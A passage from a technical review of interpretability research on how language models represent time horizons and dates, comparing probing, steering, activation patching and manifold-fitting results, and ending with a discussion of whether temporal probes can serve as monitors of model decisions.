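|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
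| Score at α = 20 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Score at α = 50 | 1.30 | 1.27 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.87 |

The highest score was 1.39 at layer 22, an increase of 1.22. The researchers convert this increase to odds by taking e^1.22, or about 3.4. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, as this conversion implies, the probability of the long-term completion rose from about 54% to 80%. Negative values of α shifted the model towards the short term.

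When the model wrote freely, steering changed its framing from triage to strategy, but a vector for strategic vocabulary could also do this. The text got worse at a strength of 60, which is close to the setting that gave the best result.

Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22 and only weakly at layer 26, where probe accuracy peaked. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call this a dissociation between probing and steering. But layers 19 to 22 are also on the accuracy plateau, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain, and so is the gap of four to seven layers.

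The comparison also depends on where the steering vector came from. If the researchers took it from layer 26, where their best probe was, and added it at every layer, the test would show where a layer-26 direction has the most effect. This may not be the layer whose own direction has the most effect. Earlier layers would be at a disadvantage, because the direction that separates near from far can change with depth. Layer 22 still did better than layer 26, so the earlier layers might have done even better with vectors from their own layers.

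The later layers may have been at a different disadvantage. Activations usually get longer with depth, so adding the same vector changes them proportionally less at layer 26 than at layer 20, and fewer layers remain to act on the change. A fairer experiment would take a vector from each layer, insert each one at every layer, and scale it to the typical activation length at the layer where it is inserted. Random vectors of the same length would show how much of the effect depends on the direction.

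Patching gave a more specific location. The researchers replaced the outputs of individual attention and MLP components, using 71 pairs of prompts with stated time horizons. The four components with the largest effects were the attention in layer 24, the MLPs in layers 35 and 31, and the attention in layer 21. Among the attention components, only layer 24's had a noising effect above 0.5, meaning that corrupting its output removed more than half of the difference between the two runs. A method that needs less compute, because it estimates patching effects from gradients, also peaked at layer 24 on a different set of prompts.

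These results only partly support a single account in which layer 24 moves the time horizon into place and the probe reads it two layers later. The steering scores partly fit this account, since a vector added after layer 24 arrives too late for that layer's attention to use. But the scores already fall at layer 23, and the probe is above 95% accurate by layer 17. The experiments also use different inputs. The probe reads an answer that someone else wrote, while the model has to make a choice in the patching prompts.

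None of these interventions isolates the information along the probe's direction. Patching replaces a component's whole output, and steering adds a vector without removing what was there. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that a probe's directions can be treated as a candidate subspace and tested with interventions. In Qwen3-4B, researchers could take a six-month prompt and a ten-year prompt and swap only the part of their activations that lies along the layer-26 probe's weights. If the model's choices changed accordingly, and swaps along random directions didn't change them, the model would be using the information that the probe reads, at least on those prompts.

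### Evidence that temporal geometry matters

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, provide evidence for the other side. Their prompts describe three people and when each did something, then ask, for example, who did it first. The researchers look for a linear projection W of the activations that arranges the dates in a proposed shape, such as a line, a circle or separate clusters. They measure the misfit on held-out examples as

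stress = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

where the sums run over pairs of examples and dᵢⱼ is the distance between two examples in the ideal shape. Calendar dates fitted a circle best, and durations fitted a line with logarithmic spacing.

The researchers added random noise to the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at the last token of each date. Noise in just two dimensions of the fitted subspace lowered accuracy, while noise in random subspaces with fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model's answers therefore depended on a low-dimensional, readable representation of the date.

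The different interventions may explain why this seems to contradict the Gemma result. Tiblias and colleagues added noise to the date where it enters the model, before later layers had passed it on. Noise at later layers had a weaker effect, and they suggest that by then the model could reconstruct the information from other tokens. Noise can also make one date look like another, whereas ablation only removes a signal. A model could therefore depend on the readable date at the date's own token but not on a copy near the end of the prompt.

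Tiblias and colleagues also report that models answer more accurately when their activations fit the proposed shape better, with a rank correlation of 0.51 (p = 0.017). They found this only in the three Llama models that performed above chance. The p-value corresponds to a small sample of about 21 combinations of model and task.

Differences between tasks could explain much of the correlation. The three tasks with only a few categories, such as seasons, have fit scores above 6 and an average accuracy of 68% in these models. The other five have fit scores below 4 and an average accuracy of 43%. Within a single task, a better fit doesn't always mean more accurate answers. On questions about historical events, accuracy was 49% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 31% for the 8-billion model and 18% for the 70-billion model, even though the fit was worst for the smallest model and best for the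 largest. The noise experiment is much stronger evidence than the correlation that the models use the information the probe reads.

### Using a temporal probe as a monitor

A probe can be a useful detector even if the model never uses the direction the probe reads, as long as the signal it reads there reliably accompanies the property of interest.

Monitoring a model's decisions is harder than sorting texts, because the signal must still accompany the decision in situations the test data may not cover. Rios-Sialer and colleagues propose comparing a model's activations with the known geometry of time horizons while it runs, and intervening if they drift. But their own model often picks an option that can't pay out before the stated deadline, so a probe could read the deadline correctly and still give no warning of the choice.

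Fadnavis and colleagues also showed that edits to the activations can disrupt the optimised subspace while the probe still gives the correct date. Such edits require access to the model's internals, so the result doesn't show how often a probe would miss an error in normal use. But it does show that a normal probe reading doesn't prove the underlying calculation is sound.

Fadnavis and colleagues built an error detector that measures how far activations at date tokens fall outside the subspace that dates usually occupy. On 979 questions about dates in clinical texts, it detected wrong answers with an AUC of 0.63. A simple measure of the model's uncertainty, based on its ten most likely next tokens, scored 0.67, a difference within the margin of error. On an earlier set of 75 questions, the detector scored 0.86, but this figure is very uncertain because the model had answered only three of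 the questions correctly.

A temporal monitor therefore needs to be tested on the decisions it is supposed to catch. For Qwen3-4B, researchers could collect cases in which the model states a long-term goal but picks a short-term option, and cases in which its goal and choice agree. They would then check whether the probe separates the two groups better than a classifier given only the text, and measure its false alarm rate. If the monitor will also trigger steering, they need to test separately whether steering improves the choice, since the best layer for reading may be a poor place to intervene.
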